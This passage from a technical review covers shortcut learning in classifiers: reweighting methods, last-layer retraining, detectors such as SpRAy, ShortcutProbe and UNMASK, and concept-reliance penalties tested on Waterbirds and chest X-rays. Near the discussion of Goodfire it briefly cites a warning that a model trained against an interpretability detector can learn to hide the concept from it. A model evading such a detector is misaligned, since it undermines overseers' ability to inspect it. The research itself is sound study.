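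Group DRO helps little if the network can memorise the training set, because every group's training loss then falls to almost zero. On the celebrity portraits, Group DRO with standard settings scored 41.1% on the worst group, the same as ordinary training. With a much stronger penalty on large network weights, which prevented memorisation, it scored 86.7%. Equal sampling came close to Group DRO on the two image datasets but not on a language task, where the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Worst-group accuracy there was 64.8% with equal sampling, 66.4% with ordinary training and 77.7% with Group DRO.

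*Deep feature reweighting* takes less compute, because it retrains only the last layer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) describes training the whole network on all the data in the ordinary way, then freezing every layer but the last and fitting a new last layer on a small dataset in which all groups are equally represented. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes this second step as logistic regression on the frozen layers' activations, which sets how much each activation counts towards each class. The method assumes that ordinary training has already encoded the intended feature, and it needs group labels, or a good substitute, to build the small dataset.

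### Generating examples for thin groups

A computer-generated dataset can be such a substitute. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, September 2026) finds groups by clustering the images of each class with CLIP, a model already trained on images and text, rather than by using the course of training. It then adapts the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce more pictures like those in each cluster. SAGE adds generated images to the training set, mostly from rare clusters. It also generates a small set with equal numbers from each group of similar clusters and uses it to retrain the last layer.

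The third dataset in the table, MetaShift, contains photographs of cats and dogs with different objects in the background.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | Celebrity portraits | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Generated images without regard to clusters | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| Generated images mostly from rare clusters | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
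| The same, with last-layer retraining | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

Most of the gain on the first two datasets came with the last-layer step, which is sensitive to the number of generated images. In a separate Waterbirds test with no generated images in the main training set, worst-group accuracy was 84.1% with 312 generated images for the last layer, 88.6% with 468 and 85.9% with 624. A balanced set of 532 real images gave 89.7%.

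Luo and colleagues use no group labels, but they do use CLIP and Stable Diffusion, which contain information from their own training data. When Luo and colleagues checked the clusters against the true spurious features, about 94% of Waterbirds images had the most common background in their cluster. They acknowledge that some rare clusters may reflect pose or lighting instead.

### When mistakes are not counterexamples

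A first model that relies on the shortcut will misclassify counterexamples, but it will also misclassify many mislabeled images. If the first model for the 1,000 images uses only the background and all the labels are correct, the error set contains exactly the 50 birds on unusual backgrounds.

Now suppose a random 10% of the labels in each group are reversed. The error set then contains 45 correctly labelled counterexamples and 95 mislabelled birds on their usual backgrounds. It misses the other 5 counterexamples because their wrong labels match the background. About two thirds of the extra weight therefore goes to wrong labels.

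The next table compares three rules that the second model could learn. For each rule, it counts disagreements with the given labels and multiplies those in the error set by λ. The bird reader is again right about 90% of birds in every group, including the mislabelled ones.

| Rule | Correct labels, λ = 1 | Correct labels, λ = 5 | Correct labels, λ = 100 | 10% wrong, λ = 1 | 10% wrong, λ = 5 | 10% wrong, λ = 100 |
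|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the background | 50 | 250 | 5,000 | 140 | 700 | 14,000 |
| Go by the bird | 100 | 120 | 595 | 180 | 540 | 9,090 |
| Answer the opposite of the background | 950 | 950 | 950 | 860 | 860 | 860 |

With correct labels, the bird reader has the lowest total for any λ between about 2.1 and 171. With 10% of the labels wrong, that range shrinks to about 1.8 to 8.6. Liu and colleagues used λ = 100 on Waterbirds. At that value, with these wrong labels, the rule with the lowest total is to answer the opposite of the background, which misclassifies about 95% of the birds. Combining the bird and background answers does not help.

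A real network can learn more than these three rules. Developers with correctly labelled validation images from every group would notice the failure and choose a smaller λ. But a λ that works on one dataset may fail on another with noisier labels.

Kumar argues that false alarms do little damage because they only add weight to examples the model already classifies correctly. This is reasonable for hard but correctly labelled images, such as a small bird half hidden by reeds, although flagging them takes weight away from the real counterexamples. The argument does not hold for mislabelled images. A network has to memorise these individually, as it does the real counterexamples, so by Kumar's own reasoning the blur test should tend to flag them.

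### When there are no counterexamples

In perfectly confounded data, a first model that has learned the shortcut makes no mistakes, so the error set is empty and the second run of Just Train Twice is the same as ordinary training. Group DRO cannot raise the weight of a group that has no examples. The blur test may still flag some images, but for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

The method in *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checks for counterexamples by comparing each example's activations with the average for each class. An example that lies closer to another class's average than to its own counts as a counterexample. In the paper's simplified model of the data, with a 95% link between the spurious feature and the class, this separates the examples that break the shortcut from those that fit it if the spurious feature is more than about 1.05 times as strong as the intended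 one. If a class has no counterexamples, the method leaves that class out when it learns its correction.

SAGE raised worst-group accuracy on MetaShift from 64.2% to 79.1%, even though the training set contains no counterexamples to find. Its cats appear only with beds and sofas, and its dogs only with benches and bicycles. SAGE clusters each class separately, so it can make more pictures of dogs on benches but is not designed to make cats on bicycles. The gain probably comes from more varied pictures and from what the pretrained models had already learned about cats and dogs. All the test photographs show the animals with shelves, which do not appear in the training set, so the result does not show how the classifier would label a cat on a bicycle.

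## Can a detector name the feature a model relies on?

SPARE's clusters were unnamed, so researchers had to inspect them to find the link between green leaves and insects. Once a feature has a name, a person can judge whether the model should use it, and developers can target it with a correction. Papers on detection often merge three judgements that need different evidence: that a feature is present in the data and correlates with a label, that the model relies on it, and that it is spurious. For example, developers may want a model to rely on the shape of a beak.

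### Testing reliance with an edit

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 200 photographs of landbirds on land, and someone suspects that it relies on the background. The direct test is to paste each bird onto a water background and count how many labels change. But cutting and pasting also leaves edges and mismatched lighting, so the control is to paste each bird onto a different land background in the same way.

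| Edit to the 200 photographs | Now labelled waterbird |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| New land background (control) | 14 |
| Water background | 130 |

The pasting seems to account for about 14 of the changed labels, and the water for the other 116, or 58% of the photographs. If the control had changed 120 labels, the test would mainly have shown that the classifier handles pasted pictures badly.

Counting changed labels misses smaller effects. If the probability of "landbird" drops from 95% to 70%, the label stays the same, so some researchers measure the change in probability instead. Both methods require a candidate feature to test, and detectors differ mainly in how they find one.

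### Clusters of heatmaps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, looked for suspect features in *heatmaps*, which show how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. Their technique starts from the model's output and divides it among the units in the layer below in proportion to their contributions. If a unit with a score of 10 received contributions of 3 and 1, the units that sent them get scores of 7.5 and 2.5. The technique repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels, whose scores add up to the original output.

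Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) computes a heatmap for every image of interest, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and clusters them. It also measures how well separated the clusters are, since a distinct cluster may reflect a different way for the model to reach the same label. A person then inspects the few clusters that stand out.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an older type of image classifier, trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. SpRAy found that the classifier had four strategies for recognising horses. One used the horse and rider, another used hurdles and similar surroundings, and two used a source tag that appeared in the corner of about a fifth of the horse images. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" output but barely changed that of a neural network trained for the same task. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari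 changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

SpRAy showed that the neural network also used a shortcut. It recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added to make images square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they inspected heatmaps by hand for all 20 classes.

Heatmaps can also show how a model's focus changes during training. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared heatmaps from successive versions of a network learning the video game Breakout. The network's focus moved from the ball to the paddle and then to the corners, where it had learned to dig tunnels through the wall, but a person still had to work out what the change meant.

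### Features that nobody suspected

A heatmap may be convincing only to someone who already knows what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a text tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to the training images of one class. To confirm that a model relied on the addition, they put it on images the model had assigned to other classes. They classed a model as defective if more than 85% of its answers switched to the linked class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every addition and class.

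The team tested three methods: one produces heatmaps, one measures how much a model depends on a concept the user defines, and one ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. When the researchers knew about the tag or stripes and tested for them, the heatmaps and the concept method could reveal that the model relied on them. Both methods did worse with the blur. None of the three reliably exposed a defective model when the researchers left the added feature out of the test.

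The heatmaps also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared them with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. For dog photographs with a tag, the simplest heatmap method scored 0.71 on the defective model and 0.76 on the normal one, so a highlighted tag was poor evidence that a model relied on the tag.

The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). Participants who were not warned about possible spurious features gave defective models a median rating of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 with none. These ratings suggest some doubt but no clear rejection. Among participants who were warned, only those using the concept method, which requires someone to name the concept first, rejected a defective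 model, giving it a median rating of 2.

Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that existing evaluations of explanation methods have serious weaknesses and that some explanations may help to detect unknown spurious correlations. They also called for new techniques that make better use of the information in explanations. SpRAy's discovery of the padding partly supports them, because the clusters exposed a pattern that people had missed in single heatmaps. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* likewise argues that explanations of individual inputs cannot show a model's systematic behaviour.

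Clustering does not solve the problem with blur, because a heatmap shows only which parts of an image the model relied on. If the background is highlighted, the model could be using blur, colour or grass. Delzer and Bender also report that SpRAy struggles with complex features and very uneven groups.

### Words from captions

A captioning model can propose names directly. Learning beyond Classes, a method described by Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024) in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, takes a trained classifier and its training images. A pretrained model writes a caption for each image, and a program extracts the nouns and adjectives and discards those that occur fewer than 10 times. For each class and word, the method then computes

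score = tanh |log (accuracy on images with the word ÷ accuracy on images without it)|

The score is 0 when the two accuracies are equal and approaches 1 as they move apart. If a classifier correctly classifies 95% of waterbirds with "water" in the caption and 60% of those without it, the score is 0.43.

On Waterbirds, the ten highest-scoring words for landbirds included "pool", "boat", "pond" and "beach". These words score highly because they are associated with mistakes, and the formula ignores the direction of the difference. The list for waterbirds included "stream", "forest" and "tree", but also "photo", "front" and "middle", which are of little use for naming a shortcut.

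The score is only indirect evidence of reliance. It compares different images, as the chest-drain comparison did, and those with "pool" in the caption may be harder for other reasons. It would be zero for every word if the classifier had memorised all its training images. It is also defined as zero when every image in a class has the word, because the word may describe the object itself. With accurate captions, the method would therefore discard "water" if every waterbird appeared on water, even though the shortcut is strongest in that case.

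The method groups images by the scores of their words and retrains the classifier to predict both the class and the group, with balanced sampling. It then recomputes the scores and repeats the process in case the classifier has started relying on another shortcut. Without group labels, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 87.3% on Waterbirds and from 45.7% to 81.2% on the celebrity portraits. Grouping images only by which words were present gave lower worst-group accuracy, so the scores helped.

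### Directions without names

Some shortcuts are hard to put into words, such as a particular pattern of pixels. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) therefore searches for shortcuts in the model's representation instead. It starts with examples from different classes that the model gives the same label, such as a waterbird on water and a landbird on water that are both labelled "waterbird". Whatever leads the model to that label in both cases might be a shortcut.

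ShortcutProbe learns a small set of directions in the representation. It projects each example's activations v onto the space that these directions span:

s = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv

The columns of A are the directions. Training adjusts them so that the readout gives the same label from s alone and s stays close to v. The method then retrains the last layer to classify the original examples correctly but to do badly when given only s.

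The directions have no names, so a person cannot easily judge whether they are spurious. A landbird that looks like a waterbird could also share a feature with waterbirds that belongs to the bird itself. In work on chest X-rays, an AI agent writes labels for features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

Zheng and colleagues used half of each validation set, without group labels, for detection and retraining. For comparison, they ran ordinary last-layer retraining on the same half, using only class labels.

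| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Last-layer retraining | ShortcutProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3% | 90.3% | 90.8% |
| Celebrity portraits | 45.6% | 72.2% | 83.4% |
| Chest X-rays | 22.0% | 72.7% | 75.0% |
| Sentence pairs | 67.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% |
| Online comments | 58.5% | 76.6% | 79.9% |

Last-layer retraining alone gave most of the gain on every dataset. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced between land and water backgrounds, so retraining on it already weakens the shortcut. ShortcutProbe improved results on Waterbirds very little when it used the training images instead. On the X-rays, even random directions worked somewhat better than retraining with no directions, so better accuracy does not prove that the method found the right feature.

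### Rules that a program can run

In text, a candidate feature can be an exact rule. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use language models to propose rules and then test whether a classifier relies on them:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that the task does not logically require. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
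2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.
3. A screening test looks at examples where the pattern is present but that label is wrong. The classifier must still choose the label more often than it does without the pattern.
4. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct answer. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The classifier counts as relying on the pattern if its probability for the associated label falls reliably and by more than a set amount.

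Ravuru and Srivastava ran this on two comparatively small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. UNMASK kept 10 patterns, including word overlap between the sentences and negation in the second. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on 9 of them and RoBERTa on 6. A strong correlation in the data was not enough to establish reliance, since neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it multiplied the odds of its associated label by about 10.

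As a control, the researchers tested BERT on film-review sentiment. Many sentiment words passed the statistical tests, but the edits confirmed none of the 5 testable patterns on one dataset and none of the 8 on another. BERT may still have used sentiment, because replacing one negative word while keeping the review negative leaves the intended feature in place, so a sound classifier's output should barely change.

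The rules can also serve as group labels. On a dataset of online comments, last-layer retraining with UNMASK's groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy in detecting toxicity from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study reported 70.1% with hand-labelled groups.

UNMASK cannot find shortcuts that do not fit into a short rule, such as topic or style. In an audit of 100 of its accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct answer. Some edits removed several patterns at once, so the measured change is an upper limit on the effect of any single pattern.

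### Who judges that a feature is spurious?

The four methods automate different parts of the work:

| Method | Presence | Reliance | Spuriousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpRAy | Finds clusters, which a person names | Heatmaps suggest it, and a person tests it | A person decides |
| Learning beyond Classes | Takes words from captions | Compares accuracy with and without the word | Assumed from the score |
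| ShortcutProbe | Finds directions without names | Tests whether the directions alone give the same label | Assumed because classes share the directions |
| UNMASK | Finds rules and tests them statistically | Edits the text | Language models judge what the task requires |

None of these methods determines which features are spurious from the training data alone, which is consistent with Lin and colleagues' impossibility result. Adebayo and colleagues leave this judgement to subject experts. UNMASK comes closest to automating it, but its language models rely on prior assumptions about the task when they propose patterns and check whether an edit preserves the right answer.

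Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two steps of UNMASK on a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, but they had no model whose reliance they could test. In the safety category, nearly all answers with apologetic refusals had the same preference label. Refusing may be the right response to a harmful request, while the apology may be incidental, and the correlation alone does not show which of the two the label depends on.

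## What can training do once the feature has been named?

When the training data contain counterexamples, a named feature can serve as a group label for reweighting or last-layer retraining, as UNMASK's rules did. Perfectly confounded data contain no counterexamples, so the two main options work on the model's activations instead. Developers can erase the concept from the representation, or leave it there and add a penalty that grows with the output's reliance on it.

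### Erasure and reliance penalties

Both options need a *concept direction*, the direction in activation space along which activations change when the concept is present. Let z be the activations at one layer, v a concept direction of length 1, and ⟨z, v⟩ the amount of v in z. The simplest form of erasure subtracts that amount:

z′ = z − ⟨z, v⟩v

The rest of the model then receives z′ instead of z. A more refined method, LEACE, makes the average activations the same with and without the concept, so no linear probe can detect the concept.

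A reliance penalty changes the training objective instead. Fel and colleagues, a team at the interpretability company Goodfire, minimise

task loss + λ × (average of ν(z, v)² over the examples)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and ν is an *attribution*, a measure of how much the concept affects the readout's score s(z), such as the score for "waterbird". They tried seven attributions, including these three:

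- *Gradient:* ν = ⟨∇s(z), v⟩, the rate at which the score changes as the activations move along v.
- *Gradient times input:* ν = ⟨∇s(z), v⟩ × ⟨z, v⟩, the same rate multiplied by the amount of the concept in the example.
- *Shuffle:* the change in the score after replacing the example's amount of the concept with another example's.

The same kind of penalty can apply to words instead of directions. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) adds the average squared attribution of flagged words to a text classifier's task loss, with λ = 0.1. An optional second term, which is closer to erasure, pulls each text's representation towards that of a counterfactual version. The penalty on flagged words was essential, and it worked best without the second term on the hardest transfers between domains.

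### A case with two numbers

Suppose the representation of a picture consists of two numbers. The bird number is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and the background number is 2 for water and −2 for land. In perfectly confounded training data, every waterbird is (1, 2) and every landbird is (−1, −2). The readout computes

s = w₁ × bird + w₂ × background

and should return 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. With squared error, the task loss is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 1)², which is zero whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises w₂ twice as fast as w₁, because the background number is twice as large. It stops at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4. A waterbird on land, (1, −2), then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the model labels it a landbird.

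The concept direction for the background is v = (0, 1). The gradient attribution is w₂, or 0.4. Gradient times input is 0.8 for a waterbird on water and −0.8 for a landbird on land. The two penalties are therefore λw₂² and 4λw₂². With either penalty and any positive λ, the total loss is zero only at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the waterbird on land now scores 1. Fel and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear readouts on fixed activations, all their penalties select the same solutions as long as at least one solution with the lowest task loss ignores the concept.

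Erasure also works here. It turns (1, 2) into (1, 0), so training has to raise w₁ to 1. But w₂ then gets no training signal and stays at its starting value, so developers may have to keep the erasure step when they use the model.

An older type of penalty would fail on this example because it targets the sensitivity of the task loss to the concept, instead of the sensitivity of the score. At w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4, the task loss and its gradient are both zero, so the penalty is zero even though the model relies mostly on the background.

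The choice of λ becomes important when the intended feature is imperfect. Suppose the bird number has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the bird alone gives the right answer about 98% of the time. The model now gets the lowest task loss by using only the background, and the penalty has to outweigh that advantage. The table gives the best weights under the gradient penalty.

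| λ | Weight on bird | Weight on background | Accuracy on unusual backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 96% |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.004 | 98% |

The training data contain no birds on unusual backgrounds, so developers cannot tell from them that λ = 1 is too weak. Increasing λ only raises the task loss on those data. Developers need other evidence to choose λ, and the obvious source is a validation set with examples from every group.

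### Results on perfectly confounded Waterbirds

In November 2026, Fel and colleagues reported results from fine-tuning every layer of DINOv2, a pretrained image network, on a perfectly confounded version of Waterbirds with 2,066 training birds. The test set showed 256 other birds on both backgrounds.

To find the background direction, they placed each of 64 birds on both a water and a land background, then averaged the difference in activations between the two versions. These 128 images needed no bird labels. Because the direction can shift as the network learns, they recalculated it every 100 training steps.

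Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%, and the penalties raised it to between 93% and 97.7%, averaged over three runs. A network that used only the background would have scored 0%, so the ordinarily trained network must already have used the birds to some extent. Applied at an intermediate layer, the penalties gave accuracies from 85.9% with gradient times input to 93.8% with shuffle, and they outperformed the erasure methods. With DINOv2 frozen and only the readout trained, both kinds of method performed nearly as well as training on balanced data.

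This is compatible with Lin and colleagues' impossibility result because the method used information beyond the training data. The 64 pairs show the same bird on different backgrounds, which the training set never does, and the researchers decided that the model should ignore the background.

The method can also make a model rely on the wrong feature. Using photographs of chain saws, Fel and colleagues trained one readout to rely on the saw and another to rely on the wood. Covering the wood lowered the second readout's "chain saw" score by about 75%, while covering the saw barely changed it. If a detector wrongly flags the intended feature as a shortcut, penalizing that feature could therefore make the model rely more on the real shortcut.

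Developers can also make the rule conditional by applying the penalty only to examples where some other concept is present. For golf balls, the team specified that the readout should rely on the tee if there was one and otherwise on the ball. In pictures with a tee, covering the tee lowered the score by about 27%, while covering the ball lowered it by about 7%.

### Why a good probe can give a poor direction

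In the frozen Waterbirds setting, the difference of means (the average activation with water minus the average with land) worked better as the concept direction than the direction of a probe trained to detect the concept. Worst-group accuracy was about 90% with the difference of means and about 80% with the probe. Fel and colleagues estimated both directions from the same balanced images and used the same penalty, gradient times input.

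The difference of means shows how the average activations change with the background, while the best linear probe gives the direction that best predicts the background. Suppose that changing the background from land to water adds 2 to one activation and nothing to a second, while a brighter picture raises both by the same amount. Brightness averages out in the difference of means, which points along (1, 0). The best linear probe subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel the brightness, so it points along (1, −1).

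A penalty along the probe's direction pushes the readout towards equal weights on the two activations. A readout with weights (1, 1) is not penalized, but its score changes by 2 when the background changes. A penalty along (1, 0) pushes the first weight to zero, which removes the dependence on the background. In the Waterbirds experiment, a direction chosen only for its correlation with the background did even worse than the trained probe, at about 61% with a linear readout and 63% with a nonlinear one.

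Estimating the difference of means also requires images in which the background varies independently of the bird. In the perfectly confounded two-number example, the average picture with water minus the average picture with land is (2, 4), which mixes bird and background. A strong penalty along that direction would push w₁ + 2w₂ towards zero, and the readout could no longer do the task.

A single name or direction may also cover too little of the shortcut. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes a classifier that scores named concepts and computes its label from those scores. On MetaShift, the original model used "bookcase", which is closely associated with indoor pictures. After plain retraining, it used "bedroom", which is too. With CBDebug, the paper's own method, none of the model's top five concepts was strongly correlated with the indoor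 or outdoor setting.

### Using a language model to choose the features

Fel and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment comes closest to letting automatic detection guide learning. The task was to recognise collapsed lung, and the main shortcut was the chest drain. The training set had 1,152 X-rays, half showing both a collapsed lung and a drain and half showing neither. The team used RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest X-rays, kept it frozen, and trained a linear readout on its activations. The procedure had six steps:

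1. Train a sparse autoencoder on RAD-DINO's activations, with 12,288 features, of which 64 are active at once.
2. Keep the 120 features that best separate training X-rays with a collapsed lung from those without.
3. For each feature, show a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the five training X-rays that activate it most, with the relevant areas highlighted. The language model describes the feature and scores it from 0 to 10. Keep features that score at least 8.
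4. Score 600 further X-rays by how strongly they activate the kept features. Among the X-rays with a collapsed lung, pair the top 40% with the bottom 40%, and do the same among those without. This gives 240 pairs.
5. Take the average difference within the pairs as the first direction, then add the main directions in which the differences vary. The best results came from subspaces with several directions.
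6. Train the readout with a penalty on its reliance on this subspace.

The team tried two prompts in the third step. One asked whether a feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line, and 24 features passed. The other asked more generally whether a feature marked something that was not itself evidence of a collapsed lung, and 38 passed, including features for electrode leads, printed text and image borders. Eighteen features passed both.

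Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with balanced training data. Penalties along a single direction based on drain labels closed most of that gap. Several penalties matched or exceeded 56.0% when they used the subspaces from the language model's scores. However, each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient could change a group's accuracy by 4 points.

The two eight-dimensional subspaces built from the language model's choices each contained nearly all of the label-based drain direction. They scored 0.982 and 0.983, where 1 means the whole direction lies within the subspace. A random subspace of that size would typically score about 0.1.

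It is less clear why some results exceeded those of balanced training. Fel and colleagues suggest that the drain varies, for example in side and position, or that the subspace also covers other shortcuts. Balancing the data by drain status would not remove correlations with electrode leads or image borders. However, the results do not show that the language model's scores were better than drain labels, because the label-based penalty used one direction while the others could use several. The team found that eight directions also beat one when the pairs came from labels.

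### What people still supplied

The researchers gave the language model much of what it needed to judge whether a feature was spurious. In the drain prompt, they stated that every collapsed-lung case in the training data had a drain. In the general prompt, they did not mention drains but listed medical devices among the possible spurious cues and described what genuine evidence of a collapsed lung looks like. A developer could write such a prompt for a well-understood disease, but writing one would be harder for a task where experts do not know which cues are valid.

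Fel and colleagues also needed drain labels to tune their method. They chose every setting, including the number of directions, by worst-group accuracy on a validation set of 100 patients, which requires knowing which of those patients had drains. As the two-number example shows, the choice of λ alone can determine whether a penalty works.

The team also used drain annotations to choose the 600 X-rays from which it built the subspace. It balanced them by disease and drain status, with 150 X-rays in each group. The team says that it used no drain annotation to build the direction, but this is true only of the pairing.

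The pairing is much easier because the data are balanced, with drains in 150 of the 300 X-rays that show a collapsed lung. Perfect scoring would put 120 X-rays with drains in the top 40% and 120 without drains in the bottom 40%. If 80% of collapsed lungs came with drains, as in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' test set, at most 60 of the bottom 120 could lack a drain. In data as confounded as the training set, none would lack a drain, and the pairs could only reflect differences such as how visible the drain was.

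The 600 X-rays also contain 300 counterexamples, which the training set lacked. The pairing step already uses the X-rays' disease labels. A developer with the same X-rays and labels could fit the linear readout to them directly, as in last-layer retraining, without an autoencoder or a language model.

Detection also came before the readout was trained, not during training. The encoder was frozen and the features were fixed, so the experiment tested whether a linear readout can learn to ignore part of an existing representation, not whether the same procedure would help a network learn a better one.

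Goodfire has a commercial interest in this work. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the company publishes its research freely but rents its interpretability tools to other AI companies. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* describes talks with OpenAI about a possible acquisition or partnership.

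No outside group appears to have replicated the results yet. Booth quotes Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Boston University, who thinks the technique "could be a breakthrough". She adds that its practical value depends partly on whether the improvements justify the human effort of identifying and interpreting a model's internal patterns. Saphra read the manuscript before publication, and the team thanks her for her comments.

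An earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *goodfire and training on interpretability*, raises a different concern about Goodfire's research. It warns that training against an interpretability technique eventually degrades it, because the model can learn to represent the same thing in a way the detector misses.

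## Does the intervention change the representation or only how it is used?

A new readout can raise worst-group accuracy without changing the representation. In the two-number example, the penalty changed only the readout's two weights, and accuracy on unusual backgrounds rose from 0% to 100%.

### What a new readout can recover

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found much the same in real networks. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson trained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird, then tested each network on ordinary Waterbirds pictures and on birds against plain grey.

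| Training images | Worst group, ordinary pictures | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained on data where the background perfectly predicted the label did badly on ordinary pictures, but it recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as a network trained only on images with the background removed. It had encoded the bird but relied too heavily on the background.

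Fitting a new last layer on group-balanced validation images therefore recovered most of the lost accuracy. The next table compares this with published results for Group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set.

| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Celebrity portraits | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
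| Sentence pairs | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| Online comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points. In 2025, *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* still described last-layer retraining as the state of the art for group robustness.

Group DRO trains the whole network, so it might also have produced a better representation. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by giving every network a new last layer fitted on balanced data. On Waterbirds, the new layer raised the score of ordinary training from 68.8% to 91.1%, while Group DRO went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, none of the robust training methods kept an advantage of more than one or two points, so their benefit had come mostly from a better last layer.

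Pretraining had a larger effect. A ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet scored 88.2% with a new last layer, compared with 92.9% after training on Waterbirds. A larger network, whose pretraining labels included many of the same bird species, scored 94.0% before training on Waterbirds and 94.3% after. Izmailov and colleagues therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning. Training on the task did improve the features on the other image datasets, including celebrity portraits and chest X-rays.

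### What the new readout learns from

Some earlier results suggested that retraining the last layer helps even when the retraining data are as skewed as the original training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that better group balance accounted for most of the benefit. They varied the size of the small groups from 5% to 100% of the large ones, separately for the original training and the retraining, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining gave clear gains only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. The encoder provides both the core and the spurious features, but the last layer still needs balanced data to learn which to use.

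A readout trained on skewed data can learn the shortcut even when the encoder was never trained on the task. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) froze an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and fitted a linear readout on the standard Waterbirds training set. The readout's worst-group accuracy was 60.2%. Readouts trained on images with balanced backgrounds averaged 82.9%, which they used as an upper bound.

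The team then tried to remove the background from the representation. Keeping only the 100 activations that depended most on the bird's part of the image raised accuracy to 67.7%. This modest gain suggests that individual activations mix bird and background information. A linear transformation did better by separating a part that predicts the bird from a part that predicts the background. A readout on the bird part reached 78.7% accuracy, and keeping only that part's 20 main directions raised accuracy to 81.7%.

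The transformation needed background labels and group-balanced training. It added no information, since a linear readout of the transformed activations is also a linear readout of the original ones. It helped by making the background harder to use for a readout trained on skewed data.

### When the old representation is not enough

A new readout cannot use an intended feature that the encoder never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment in which each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new readout could identify the vehicle almost as well as a network trained without the digits. When the digit always matched, a new readout could not identify the vehicle with high accuracy. When they replaced the vehicle with clothing or a second digit, a new readout could still identify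 the replacement even if the first digit always matched the label, although the original network had scored 0% on its worst group.

An encoded feature may also be too weak for retraining the last layer to be enough. The same team measured how often networks classify by shape when an object's shape and texture indicate different labels. A network trained on ImageNet chose the shape label for 21.4% of pictures. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

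If the encoder has learned the intended feature well, developers have balanced data, and nobody will change the readout afterwards, the old representation may be good enough. Each later change can bring the shortcut back:

- *A new readout.* Someone who replaces the last layer using skewed data may get a background reader again, as in the ResNet-50 experiment.
- *Further training.* In the two-number example with an imperfect bird number, if developers drop a strong penalty and continue training on the same data, accuracy on unusual backgrounds falls from 98% to 0%.
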